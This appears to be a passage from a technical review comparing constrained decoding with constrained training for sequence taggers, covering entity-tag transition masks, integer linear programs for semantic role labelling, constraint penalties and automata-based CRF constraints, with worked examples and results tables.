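| CoNLL-2003 | 4 | 91.61 | 91.44 | 71.2% | 94.0% |
| WNUT-17 | 6 | 40.33 | 40.59 | 74.3% | 97.0% |
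| Snips | 39 | 96.04 | 96.07 | 26.7% | 91.1% |
| OntoNotes | 18 | 87.43 | 86.13 | 15.9% | 55.9% |

Only the OntoNotes difference was statistically significant. The paper gives the threshold as p < 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05, but the 1.3-point gap is five times the larger standard deviation. Four of the company's own datasets also showed no significant difference.

Training with cross-entropy took 51.2 percent as long as training the CRF. Estimated carbon emissions fell only to 65 percent of the CRF's, because the faster computation drew 1.3 times as much power. The saving applies only to training, since both taggers need Viterbi to decode.

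The last two columns of the table come from the group's attempt to explain why OntoNotes was different. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one label in the dataset. "Chicago", for example, is part of a location in "the Chicago River" and part of an organisation in "the Chicago Bears". If the previous label is B-LOC, the rules exclude I-ORG, which resolves the ambiguity. On OntoNotes, the rules resolve only 15.9 percent of ambiguous words. The mask can't help with the rest because it treats all legal pairs alike, whereas a CRF can learn that some legal pairs are more common.

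The number of entity types does not explain the result, because Snips has more than twice as many as OntoNotes and the mask still did as well as the CRF on it. Snips also has a low share of unambiguous words. Lester's group points to a second property, whether an entity's first and last words each keep the same label wherever they occur. Once an entity has begun, the tagger only has to decide where it ends, and 91.1 percent of Snips entities end in an unambiguous word. This explanation is plausible, but the group fitted two explanations to four public datasets, and the mask did badly on only one of them. The measures are more useful as a warning sign for new data than as a prediction.

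Under B-I-O, the share of CoNLL-2003 entities with an unambiguous last word drops from 94.0 to 57.4 percent, because the scheme has no label for endings. This is consistent with early experiments, in which the mask produced smaller gains with B-I-O.

The group also tried adding the mask to the CRF during training. F1 on CoNLL-2003 rose from 91.55 to 91.61, not a significant increase, but the CRF reached its best performance sooner, after an average of 60.6 passes over the data instead of 72.4.

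### Masking in training as well

Wei and colleagues kept the CRF and asked whether to apply the mask during training as well. Their masked CRF normalises over legal sequences only, so it is a form of constrained training. Implementing it takes a few lines of code, which reset the scores of the illegal pairs to a large negative constant after each weight update. They proved that the loss and its gradients approach those of the exactly constrained model as the constant goes to minus infinity.

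They justify this by arguing that masking only during decoding creates a mismatch, because the CRF has learned to divide its probability among all sequences but then selects from a smaller set.

On development data from eight datasets, a CRF on top of BERT, a pretrained language encoder, predicted 903 illegal entities, whose labels broke the B-I-O rules. Only 65 of these were correct after the standard repair. Illegal entities were usually 1 or 2 percent of all predictions but 10 to 40 percent of the wrong ones.

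The main experiment compared four treatments of these errors. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over ten runs. The first four datasets are in Chinese, and the other three are in English.

| Dataset | CRF, I turned into B | CRF, illegal entities discarded | Mask in decoding only | Mask in training and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 94.8 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| MSRA | 93.7 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
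| OntoNotes (Chinese) | 81.2 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| Weibo | 64.5 | 65.7 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| ATIS | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| Snips | 93.7 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| CoNLL-2000 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |

Compared with the standard repair of turning I into B, masking in decoding gains 1.0 point on average and masking in training adds another 0.3, so about three quarters of the total gain is available without changing the training. Wei's group concludes that the improvement comes mainly from masking in training. That is true if the baseline is discarding the illegal entities (the second column), which masking in decoding beats by at most 0.1.

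The extra 0.3 is probably real, because it is positive on all seven datasets, but the group reports no significance test and some of the results vary a lot between runs. On Weibo, a social media dataset with only about 1,300 training sentences, the masked CRF's best run scored 72.4 and its average was 66.5. A BERT tagger with no CRF averaged 67.5 on the same data when its illegal entities were discarded.

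The group also shows that the masked CRF has a much lower loss on development data. The lower loss confirms that the ordinary CRF gives some probability to illegal sequences, but it is not evidence of better labelling, because leaving those sequences out of the total lowers the loss even if the ranking of the legal ones stays the same.

### Entity taggers in 2025 and 2026

Lester's main comparison leaves out a plain tagger without the mask, and Wei's leaves out one with it. In *Diffusion-MF*, Floquet, Le Roux and Tomeh (2026) compared the two on CoNLL-2003, using a scheme equivalent to IOBES. They trained a plain tagger and decoded it both by taking the top label for each word and by Viterbi with a fixed mask.

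For a tagger without a pretrained encoder, the mask raised F1 from 69.72 to 73.75. Recall rose from 61.93 to 72.70 while precision fell from 79.77 to 74.89, because the scorer ignores malformed entities and the mask turns many of them into complete ones, some of them wrong. A CRF reached an F1 of 78.89. With the large version of BERT, the mask barely changed F1, which was 91.80 without it and 91.74 with it, while the CRF reached 92.11. Since ignoring malformed entities amounts to discarding them, the BERT result is consistent with Wei's finding that a mask in decoding is hardly better than discarding.

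The mask can also lower F1. Floquet and colleagues applied it to an older model that generates each label as a string of bits and doesn't score the alternatives. They built substitute scores from the distance between bit strings, and F1 with BERT fell from 92.38 to 92.07. Constrained decoding relies on the tagger's second and third choices, so it needs scores that rank them sensibly.

The speed advantage has probably shrunk as well. In a part-of-speech experiment at the accuracy of a pretrained encoder, the plain tagger trained on 181 sentences per second and the CRF on 133, so the plain tagger needed 73 percent of the CRF's time rather than half. *Bregman Conditional Random Fields* (Corro, Lacroix and Le Roux, 2025) also presents a CRF variant that runs in parallel and gives comparable results faster.

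Lester's recipe is nevertheless still used. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text so that other software can remove it, has 33 labels for eight categories. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe training it with a per-word loss and enforcing the legal transitions with Viterbi at inference time. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) likewise combines a pretrained encoder and a single output layer with a constrained decoder.

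Users of Privacy Filter can adjust six transition scores at run time, for example to make the model start entities more readily and miss fewer of them. They can't add or redefine a category without further training. Being able to change rules later is very useful to the process analysts but of little use here, because the label set determines which transitions are legal.

A label sequence with only legal transitions can also be badly wrong. When de Bourcy and colleagues broke a web address across several lines, the model labelled two pieces of it as people's names, and each piece was a well-formed entity.

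Other recent systems avoid the mask. *A Lightweight Hybrid Transformer-CRF Architecture for Multi-Type Bangla Medical Entity Recognition* (2026) adds an ordinary CRF to prevent illegal sequences, although a learned CRF only makes them less likely. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) scores each word as a possible start, end or inside of an entity and accepts a span only if all its scores pass a threshold. As *Decoding Text Spans for Efficient and Accurate Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) explains, a tagger can also classify whole spans of text. It then has no transitions to forbid. Language models can mark entities while copying out the text, and Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, use constraints to keep the copy exact.

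### Why these rules suit inference time

The B-I-O rules concern only adjacent labels, so a Viterbi table can enforce them exactly and with little computation. They have no exceptions, because they define the notation; no correct labelling has an I-PER straight after an O. Human annotators still make such mistakes. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), a collection of entity datasets in more than 50 languages, reports 108 automatic corrections of invalid labels, and another 32 by hand in a Galician dataset. These errors matter more if the mask on illegal transitions is applied during training, because the masked model gives the annotated sequence a probability of zero and cannot learn from it properly until someone repairs it. A tagger that uses the mask only in decoding can train on the sentence as it stands.

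A good tagger learns most of these rules from its examples. If it already gives legal sequences a total probability of 0.98, constrained training lowers the loss by only −log 0.98, or about 0.02, so it has little benefit. But more examples do not remove the last few violations. When Wei and colleagues increased the MSRA training data tenfold, the share of illegal entities fell only from 2.4 to 1.8 percent. The mask removes these entities without retraining.

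## Semantic role labelling: how the amount of training data changes the comparison

Semantic role labelling is the task of finding who did what to whom in a sentence. In "I left my pearls to my daughter-in-law in my will", the verb is "left", "I" is the person leaving something, "my pearls" are the thing left, and "to my daughter-in-law" identifies who receives them. PropBank, a corpus with hand-annotated roles, labels these phrases A0, A1 and A2. Its core roles run from A0 to A5, and their meaning depends on the verb.

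A tagger can label semantic roles by giving each word or short phrase a role, or O if it has none. The best-known rule is that a verb can't have two arguments with the same core role. Chang, Rizzolo and Roth (2010), in *Integer Linear Programming in NLP*, list several others. Arguments may not overlap, some verbs don't take certain roles, and a word that refers back to an argument, like "which" in "the pearls which I left", requires that argument to be present.

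The B-I-O rules concern neighbouring labels and only define a notation. The rule against repeating a role can involve phrases at opposite ends of a sentence, and it carries information about meaning, because once "my pearls" is the A1, no other phrase can be. A tagger therefore has more to gain from learning this rule, but researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether to train with it. In *Learning and Inference over Constrained Output* (2005), Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues concluded that training with the rules works better when the individual classifiers are hard to learn, but may need many examples to show any advantage. In *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (2019), Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues found that training with the rules helps most when examples are few.

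### Constrained inference as an integer linear program

Suppose a classifier has looked at three phrases separately and produced these probabilities:

| Phrase | A0 | A1 | A2 | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| my pearls | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| to my daughter-in-law | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The top labels are A0, A1 and A1, with a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. They repeat A1, and the rule alone doesn't determine which of the two phrases should change.

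An integer linear program settles this with the scores. It has a variable x(i, r) for each phrase i and label r, equal to 1 if the phrase gets that label and 0 if not. The solver maximises

Σ x(i, r) · log p(i, r)

subject to two sets of conditions:

- for each phrase i, the sum of x(i, r) over all labels is 1, so that it gets exactly one label
- for each core role r, the sum of x(i, r) over all phrases is at most 1, so that no role occurs twice

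The problem has 12 variables, three equations and three inequalities. Its best solution is A0, A1, A2, with a probability of 0.192. Keeping A1 for the last phrase and changing "my pearls" would give at most 0.08. Other rules can each be written in one line. If the verb can't have an A2, the sum of x(i, A2) over all phrases is 0. If a phrase can be labelled as referring back to an A1 only when there is an A1, its variable for the referring label must be no greater than the sum of x(j, A1) over all phrases.

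According to Srikumar and Roth, researchers first used integer programs in language processing for information extraction and machine translation. Roth and Yih (2005), in *Integer Linear Programming Inference for Conditional Random Fields*, extended the method to CRFs. A CRF scores pairs of adjacent labels, so each variable now stands for a move from one label to the next, and the equations make the chosen moves form a single path through the sentence. Viterbi finds the shortest path if the length of each move is its negative score.

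Without further rules, the problem is easy because the solver can let the variables take fractional values and will still find a whole-number solution. Rules about distant labels can remove this guarantee, but Roth and Yih report that commercial solvers of the time handled sparse problems with thousands of variables in a second. A sentence of ten phrases with seven labels needs 455 variables (9 × 49 + 14). Chang and colleagues report that a role labeller of this kind processes about seven sentences per second.

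Viterbi decoding can enforce the rule against repeated roles exactly, without an integer program, if its table also records which of the six core roles have already appeared. The table then needs up to 64 times as many entries. Täckström, Ganchev and Das later designed a dynamic program that handles most of the rules used in earlier work and found the same solutions as a general solver several times faster.

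### Adding the rules after training

Roth and Yih tested their method on PropBank data. They divided each sentence into chunks, which are short phrases, and gave each chunk one of seven labels, A0 to A5 or O. They trained one CRF by maximum likelihood and another with the voted perceptron. The perceptron runs inference on each training sentence and, if the output is wrong, shifts the weights towards the features of the correct output and away from those of the predicted one. They also trained local classifiers, which label each chunk without using its neighbours' labels.

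Then they added five rules, one at a time, at inference only. The "candidate" rule uses a heuristic that proposes stretches of text as possible arguments, and requires all the chunks in a stretch to have the same label. The last rule excludes roles that PropBank doesn't list for the verb. The table shows F1.

| Rules applied at inference | CRF, maximum likelihood | CRF, perceptron | Local classifier, voted perceptron |
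|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.46 | 69.14 | 58.15 |
| No repeated role | 67.10 | 69.74 | 64.33 |
| + Candidates | 71.78 | 73.64 | 74.17 |
| + At least one argument | 71.71 | 73.71 | 74.02 |
| + The verb is O | 71.72 | 73.78 | 74.03 |
| + Roles the verb allows | 71.94 | 73.91 | 74.49 |
| Training time in hours | 48 | 38 | 0.8 |

Every row in a column uses the same trained weights, so the researchers could try six sets of rules without retraining. As rules were added, the local classifier went from 11 points behind the perceptron CRF to slightly ahead. The rule against repeated roles raised the local classifier's score by 6.2 points but each CRF's by only about 0.6. A CRF can learn some of the information in the rules through its scores for adjacent labels, whereas the local classifier can get it only from the rules.

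The largest gains came from the candidate rule, which is partly a hint about the particular sentence. It gives the tagger boundaries that the heuristic found and that the tagger would otherwise have to find itself.

Roth and Yih also retrained the perceptron CRF with all five rules in its inference step. With the rules applied in both training and testing, it scored 69.82, which is 4 points below the same CRF with the rules added only after training and less than a point above the CRF with no rules. Training took 145 hours instead of 38. They could not do the same with maximum likelihood, because it requires the total probability of all legal outputs and an integer program finds only the best one.

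The local classifier's lead over the perceptron CRF is only 0.58 points, and no significance test is reported. Three other local learning algorithms, with all the rules, scored between 70.36 and 72.04, below that CRF. The difference in training time is much clearer. With the rules applied at inference, 48 minutes of training gave about the same accuracy as 38 hours.

### When training through the rules pays off

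Roth and Yih suggested that the constrained CRF did badly because it needed more examples. Punyakanok and colleagues examined this by comparing two strategies. In "learning plus inference", each classifier trains separately and the rules apply only to the trained classifiers' output. In "inference-based training", the rules also apply to the output during training, and the weights change only where that constrained output is wrong.

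In the sentence about the pearls, the classifier scores A1 above A2 for "to my daughter-in-law", although A2 is correct. Separate training corrects this mistake. Inference-based training leaves the weights unchanged because the rule has already turned the output into A0, A1, A2. The classifier therefore still scores A1 above A2 for such phrases, and it will mislabel them when the sentence has no stronger candidate for A1.

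The rule can also replace a correct label with a wrong one. If the classifier scores some other phrase too highly as the A1, "my pearls" has to take a different label, and inference-based training then adjusts the weights for both phrases. Whether a phrase leads to an update therefore depends on the whole sentence, which makes the learning problem harder. The advantage is that the classifiers can jointly learn to give correct labels in cases where none of them could do so alone.

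Chang and colleagues summarise the theory behind this in two upper bounds on the error:

Learning plus inference: opt + √( (d log m + log 1/δ) / m )

Inference-based training: 0 + √( (c d log m + c² d + log 1/δ) / m )

Here m is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of each classifier, c is the number of labels predicted together, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term opt is the lowest error the classifiers can reach when trained separately. Inference-based training avoids this error, assuming a jointly correct solution exists, but its second term is larger because it must fit all c labels at once.

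With d = 100, c = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second bound becomes lower only after about 340,000 examples if opt is 0.1, or about 80,000 if opt is 0.2. If opt is 0, it never becomes lower. Bounds of this type are far too loose to predict real error rates, but they show why the second is lower only with both difficult classifiers and plentiful data.

Experiments by Punyakanok and colleagues agreed with this. On simulated data, learning plus inference did better the easier the separate problems were. It also did better on semantic role labelling, and the trade-off became clearer when the group made the classifiers' task harder by giving them fewer features. "Hard to learn" means that the features contain too little information for a classifier to succeed alone. A shortage of examples also makes classifiers inaccurate, but it does not favour inference-based training, which needs more examples than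 learning plus inference.

### Adjusting the weights for each sentence

Constrained inference normally leaves the trained weights alone. Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, proposed changing them temporarily for each input. Their method needs a function g that is zero if an output obeys the rule and positive if it does not. For each sentence, it works as follows:

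1. Copy the trained weights.
2. Run the network's ordinary inference with the copy.
3. If the output obeys the rule, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, change the copied weights slightly to lower the score of this output, by an amount that depends on g, while pulling them back towards the original weights.
5. Return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The next sentence starts again from the original weights. The method doesn't need correct labels, since it only checks whether the output is legal. It also doesn't need to search over legal outputs, because lowering the score of one illegal output tends to lower the scores of similar ones that depend on the same weights.

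For role labelling, the rule required every argument to match a unit in the sentence's syntactic parse tree. In "it is really like this, just look at the bus signs", the network labelled "really like this" as ARG2. The tree contains the units "like this" and "is really like this", but not "really like this". The labels stayed the same through six rounds. In the seventh, "really" became an adverbial modifier and "like this" became ARG2, which is the correct labelling. The rule had only excluded the old span, so the new boundary and the new role for "really" came from what the network had already learned.

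The group trained the same network on different fractions of the OntoNotes corpus and compared its method with A*, an earlier search method for constrained decoding.

| Training data used | Sentences breaking the rule | Of these, fully repaired | F1 before | F1 after weight adjustment | F1 after A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.90% | 52.85% | 67.28 | 69.97 | 67.97 |
| 10% | 14.15% | 44.28% | 78.56 | 80.18 | 78.87 |
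| 40% | 11.06% | 47.89% | 82.57 | 84.03 | 82.98 |
| 70% | 10.54% | 46.22% | 83.55 | 84.83 | 83.90 |
| 100% | 9.82% | 42.25% | 84.40 | 85.63 | 84.51 |

The gain fell from 2.69 points with 1 percent of the training data to 1.23 points with all of it, mostly because the better networks' predictions broke the rule less often. But a hundredfold increase in data only halved the share of sentences with predictions that broke it.

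These gains are probably larger than a working system would get. The parse trees came from the corpus's own annotation, so the rule gave the network correct information about sentence structure. For new text, the trees would have to come from a parser, and some would be wrong.

The method also does not guarantee that the output follows the rules. With the fully trained network and a limit of 10 rounds, it failed to repair more than half of the outputs that broke them, leaving about 5.7 percent of all sentences in violation. Raising the limit to 30 increased the repaired share by 11 percentage points and F1 by 0.34, but nearly doubled the running time for the test set, from 288 to 556 minutes. Ordinary Viterbi decoding took 109 minutes and A* took 377.

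The same weakness helped when some of the rules conflicted with the correct labels. A* enforced these noisy constraints more strictly and lowered F1 from 84.40 to 77.48. Weight adjustment raised F1 from 84.40 to 84.87, because it often dropped a doubtful argument instead of replacing it with a wrong one. Precision rose by 1.48 points and recall fell by 0.53. Despite the higher F1, the share of sentences with every label correct fell by 0.92 points.

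Lee and colleagues give two further reasons for applying rules at inference time even when training data is plentiful. First, a network breaks the rule more often on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. A network trained only on news broke the rule in 18.1 percent of news sentences and 26.9 percent of sentences from broadcast conversations.

Second, a network can fit its training data perfectly without learning the rule. The group trained a network to rewrite strings, replacing each "az" with "aaa" and each "bz" with "zb", so the output should contain three times as many a's as the input. It made no errors on its training strings, which had up to 20 letters, but on strings of 21 to 24 letters it sometimes got the number of a's wrong. Weight adjustment repaired 65.2 percent of these failures within 100 rounds.

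### Adding the rules to the training loss

Nandwani and colleagues argue that applying rules only at inference "is bound to be sub-optimal", because the network trained without them. They accept that a network could learn the rules from data, but only with a lot of it.

Their method first uses soft logic to turn each rule into arithmetic on the network's probabilities. The value of "not P" is 1 minus the value of P, and the value of "P or Q" is the sum of the two values, capped at 1. In the earlier two-step example, A had a probability of 0.6, C had 0.1, and A had to be followed by C. This rule means "not A, or C", so its value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A fully satisfied rule has a value of 1, so the shortfall is 0.5, close to the 0.54 probability that the tagger gave to rule-breaking sequences.

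For each rule k, the method adds up the shortfalls over the training examples to get hₖ(w), where w stands for the network's weights. It then trains on the Lagrangian

L(w, λ) = loss(w) + Σₖ λₖ hₖ(w)

The multiplier λₖ sets the penalty for breaking rule k. Training begins with every λ at zero, so the network first learns from the labels alone. It then alternates between raising each λₖ in proportion to hₖ and updating the weights to reduce the whole expression. The penalty for a rule therefore keeps growing as long as the network keeps breaking it. The number of weight updates between changes to λ grows steadily, and the group's proof that the procedure converges to a local solution relies on this.

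The group trains with a constraint penalty whose weight is set automatically. It calls the constraints hard, but nothing enforces them after training. In the group's comparison, an earlier penalty with a fixed weight performed about as well at its best weight, but finding that weight took an extensive search.

The output can break the rule even when the shortfall is zero. Suppose step 1 has three possible labels, with A at 0.4 and the others at 0.3 each, while C has 0.4 and D has 0.6. The value of the rule is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the penalty is zero. But the top labels are A and D, which break the rule.

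For role labelling, the penalty covered two sets of rules. One required arguments to match units of the parse tree, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and the other required legal transitions between labels in a scheme equivalent to IOBES. The group supplied parse trees to the network only during training, so constrained inference with Viterbi could enforce only the transition rules.

| Method | F1, 1% of data | F1, 5% | F1, 10% | Violations, 1% | Violations, 5% | Violations, 10% |
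|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.99 | 72.64 | 76.04 | 14,857 | 9,708 | 7,704 |
| Penalty in training | 66.21 | 74.27 | 77.19 | 9,406 | 7,461 | 5,836 |
| Constrained inference | 67.90 | 75.96 | 78.63 | 5,737 | 4,247 | 3,654 |
| Both | 68.71 | 76.51 | 78.72 | 5,039 | 3,963 | 3,476 |

The penalty alone helped most when data was scarce, gaining 3.2 points with 1 percent of the data and 1.2 with 10 percent. But constrained inference alone beat the penalty alone by 1.4 to 1.7 points at every size and left fewer violations, despite using fewer rules. The claim that inference alone is suboptimal holds only in that using both methods was better still. Adding the penalty to constrained inference gained 0.81 points with 1 percent of the data, 0.55 with 5 percent and 0.09 with 10 percent.

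The violation counts may explain why the penalty added so little. Viterbi removes illegal transitions, so the violations left under constrained inference should all concern the parse tree. The penalty reduced these by only 12 percent with the smallest training set and 5 percent with the largest. To follow the tree rule on new sentences, the network would have to infer much of their syntax, which the group compares to learning a significant part of parsing.

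The penalty did much better on two other tasks. In one, a network predicted both the entity label and the part of speech of each word, and the rules specified which parts of speech each entity label allows. The group trained the network on sets of 400 to 37,206 sentences. The penalty brought violations close to zero at every size and raised F1, mostly with the smaller training sets. Adding constrained inference to the penalty gave no further gain.

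When constrained inference alone ran until every rule held, F1 fell below that of the unconstrained network, so the group stopped it early and accepted many violations. F1 probably fell because forcing two predictions to agree can replace a correct entity label with one that matches a wrong part of speech. Constrained inference also took 3 to 15 times as long as running the network trained with the penalty.

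The other task, assigning types to entities, is not sequence tagging, but it shows that the penalty's benefit need not shrink as training data grows. The rules specify which types imply or exclude one another. The penalty raised mean average precision, a ranking score, by 11.5 points with 5 percent of the data and by 12.3 with all of it. The unconstrained network's output violated the rules more than 22,000 times in both cases, and the penalty reduced the violations to 25 and 12 respectively. The training labels violated the rules more than 630,000 times, so training on more of them could not teach the network to follow the rules.

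### A common benchmark

These groups used different data, rules and models, so their results are hard to compare. Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023) observe in *GLUECons* that most researchers had tested their methods only against networks that ignore the rules. They therefore assembled nine tasks, each with its rules written in first-order logic. The tasks include B-I-O tagging, finding entities and the relations between them, classifying images into a hierarchy, keeping answers to related questions consistent, and solving Sudoku puzzles.

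The benchmark compares integer linear programming at inference time with two training methods, the Lagrangian method of Nandwani and colleagues and Sampling-Loss. Sampling-Loss trains the network to produce outputs that obey the rules and treats each rule as a black box, so nobody has to translate it into soft logic. The benchmark measures accuracy, rule violations, running time during training and inference, performance with small and full training sets, the effect on simple and complex networks, and which forms of rule each method can express.

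Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues used only one inference-time method because they expected the type of optimisation to make little difference, and they report that their results support this. In Lee and colleagues' role-labelling results, however, weight adjustment beat A* by 0.9 to 2.0 points with the same rules and trained networks. But both methods left many rule violations, and two exact solvers given the same scores and rules would find equally good solutions.

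In Buleshnyi and colleagues' experiments on artificial tasks, repairing the output after training worked better than using a layer that corrected it during training. That layer is closer to inference-based training than to training with a penalty.

### Why scarce data affects the two forms of training differently

The interventions studied in 2005 and 2019 have almost opposite effects on what the network learns from each example. The findings seem to conflict only because both concern "training with constraints".

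A penalty gives the network corrections beyond those it gets from labels. In the sentence about the pearls, the classifier assigns a total probability of 0.569 to labellings that repeat a core role. The penalty lowers this figure whether or not anyone has labelled the sentence. In their entity experiments, Nandwani and colleagues improved accuracy further by adding unlabelled sentences. This extra information helps most when labels are scarce.

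In inference-based training, the perceptron makes no update when the rule repairs the output, so the network never learns to get that label right by itself. It learns less from each sentence while also having to fit all the labels jointly, and both are problems when there are few training sentences. Wang and colleagues mathematically analyse the related difference between a penalty and constrained inference.

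The choice of loss also matters. With a likelihood loss, constrained training continues to learn after the constrained output is correct. The legal labellings of the three phrases have a total probability of 0.431, so conditioning on the rule gives the correct one a probability of 0.192 / 0.431 = 0.445. The loss falls from 1.65 to only 0.81, so the weights keep shifting towards the correct labelling and away from the other legal ones. This may be why the masked CRF of Wei and colleagues gained a little from constrained training while the perceptron CRF of Roth and Yih lost 4 points. Täckström and colleagues also trained on the constrained likelihood and significantly improved on their local model. They used a dynamic program, which can compute the total probability of the legal labellings, whereas an integer program can't.

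In semantic role labelling, applying the rules only at inference beat both the penalty alone and inference-based training of a perceptron. However, no experiment here compares a penalty with inference-based training on the same data, and the 2005 classifiers were much simpler than the 2019 networks. With few labelled sentences, a penalty is worth adding to constrained inference, especially if unlabelled text is available.

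## Constraining a tagger to a regular language in training or only in decoding

*Constraining Linear-Chain CRFs to Regular Languages* (Papay, Klinger and Padó, 2021) proved that, for CRFs trained by likelihood, such as the masked CRF, constrained training can never give a higher expected loss than constrained decoding. The proof covers every rule that a finite automaton can check.

### Rules as automata

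A finite automaton is a set of states joined by labelled edges. It begins in a start state and reads a label sequence from left to right, at each step following an edge that carries the next label. It accepts the sequence if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Here a language is a set of sequences, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those sequences.

The rule that a verb has at most one A1 needs two states, "no A1 yet" and "A1 seen", both accepting. The label A1 leads from "no A1 yet" to "A1 seen", and every other label leads from each state back to itself. No A1 edge leaves "A1 seen", so a sequence with two A1s has no path.

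The state records the information about earlier labels that is still needed to check the rule, so two states can enforce a rule about phrases at opposite ends of a sentence. Two rules combine into one automaton, each of whose states pairs a state from the first rule's automaton with one from the second's. As Tromble and Eisner (2006) explain in *A fast finite-state relaxation method for enforcing global constraints on sequence decoding*, automata with m and n states can therefore produce one with m × n. Forbidding repeats of all six core roles takes 2⁶ = 64 states, the same factor by which the Viterbi table grew when it recorded the roles already used.

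Some languages are not regular. For example, checking that brackets match at any nesting depth requires counting without limit. But every finite set of sequences is regular, so any rule on sequences of limited length has an automaton, although it may be enormous.

### Turning edges into tags

Suppose that only the sequences acd, bcd and bce are legal. Barring pairs of neighbouring labels can't enforce this, because the pair c e is legal after b but not after a. An automaton can enforce it by keeping two routes apart:

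- start –a→ 1 –c→ 2 –d→ end
- start –b→ 3 –c→ 4 –d or e→ end

Papay and colleagues build a new CRF whose tags are the edges of the automaton. This one has seven edges, counting d and e on the lower route separately, so the new CRF has seven tags in place of the five labels. Two of them stand for c, one after a and one after b. The new CRF takes its scores from the old one:

- A pair of tags gets the old score for their two labels if the first edge ends where the second begins, and −∞ if it does not.
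- A single tag gets the old score for its label, except that a first tag must leave the start state and a last tag must reach an accepting state. Otherwise its score is −∞.

The c after a can't precede e, because no e edge leaves state 2. The new CRF excludes every illegal sequence and gives each legal one its old total score, so its distribution is the old one conditioned on the rule. This requires each legal sequence to have only one path through the automaton, since the new CRF would count a sequence with two paths twice. Any automaton can be converted to meet this requirement.

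Because the two CRFs share weights, one can train the ordinary CRF and use its weights in the new one (constrained decoding) or train the new one directly (constrained training). The forward and Viterbi algorithms work unchanged in both.

Both algorithms take time proportional to the square of the number of tags. Finding the smallest suitable automaton is NP-complete, so for large sets of rules people usually design one by hand. Papay and colleagues also suggest merging edges that leave the same state with the same label.

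### The proof

Let K be the rule, P_u the distribution of the CRF after ordinary training, and P_c the distribution of the CRF after constrained training. E stands for the average over the distribution that the data comes from. The three expected losses are:

- unconstrained: E[ −ln P_u(y|x) ]
- constrained decoding: E[ −ln P_u(y|x,K) ]
- constrained training: E[ −ln P_c(y|x,K) ]

Constrained decoding can't have a higher loss than the unconstrained CRF. Every correct sequence y obeys K, so conditioning divides its probability by P_u(K|x), which is at most 1:

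−ln P_u(y|x,K) = −ln P_u(y|x) + ln P_u(K|x)

The last term is never positive. On average, conditioning lowers the loss by E[ −ln P_u(K|x) ], which is the semantic loss of the trained model. Conditioning leaves the loss unchanged only if the model assigns zero probability to illegal sequences.

Constrained training can't have a higher loss, E[ −ln P(y|x,K) ], than constrained decoding, because it minimises that loss over all possible weights, including those that ordinary training produces.

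The proof relies on three assumptions. First, every correct sequence in the data must obey the rule, since a single violation makes both constrained losses infinite. Real annotations can fail this condition. Tromble and Eisner found that the correct labels violated Roth and Yih's "candidate" rule in 90 of 4,305 cases. Second, both kinds of training must choose from the same family of weights. Third, constrained training must find the minimum of its loss. This is realistic for a CRF whose scores can vary freely, because the loss is convex and has no false minima, but it isn't guaranteed when a neural network produces the scores.

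The averages are also over the whole data distribution. On a small sample, constrained training reaches the lowest loss on that sample but may still do worse on new sentences.

A lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.85 and predicts A, so it is right 60 percent of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.49 has an expected loss of 0.70, but it predicts B and is right 40 percent of the time.

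The proof also does not establish how large the difference is. If the ordinary CRF can represent the data distribution exactly, ordinary training with enough data will recover that distribution, and all three losses will be equal. Constrained training can therefore help only when the CRF is too simple to represent the distribution exactly.

### Two examples worked by hand

Papay and colleagues built such a case from the three legal sequences above. The input is always the same, and the correct output is acd with probability 0.4, bcd with 0.3 and bce with 0.3.

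The middle label is always c, and a CRF links only neighbours, so an ordinary CRF treats the first and last labels as independent. Its best fit matches how often each one occurs. The first label is a with probability 0.4 and b with 0.6, and the last is d with 0.7 and e with 0.3. Multiplying these gives the "Ordinary CRF" column below. Constrained decoding removes ace and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.88.

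| Sequence | Data | Ordinary CRF | Constrained decoding | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acd | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| bcd | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| bce | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| ace (illegal) | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 1.284 | 1.156 | 1.089 |

Constrained decoding picks bcd, which is correct 30 percent of the time, and constrained training picks acd, which is correct 40 percent of the time. Papay and colleagues trained both models and got the probabilities in the last two columns.

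Constrained training reaches the right probabilities by weighting a at 4/3 and b, d and e at 1. The legal sequences acd, bcd and bce then have weights of 4/3, 1 and 1, a ratio of 0.4 : 0.3 : 0.3. An ordinary CRF can't use these weights because they would also give ace a weight of 4/3, making it as probable as acd. To keep ace improbable, ordinary training has to lower the scores of a and e, which also makes acd and bce less probable than they should be.

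In this way, a rule applied in training can change an output that breaks no rule. The ordinary CRF's first choice, bcd, is legal, so its violation rate is zero and constrained decoding doesn't change its output. Constrained training does change it, because the weights no longer have to make ace unlikely. If someone later removed the rule, ace would tie for first place.

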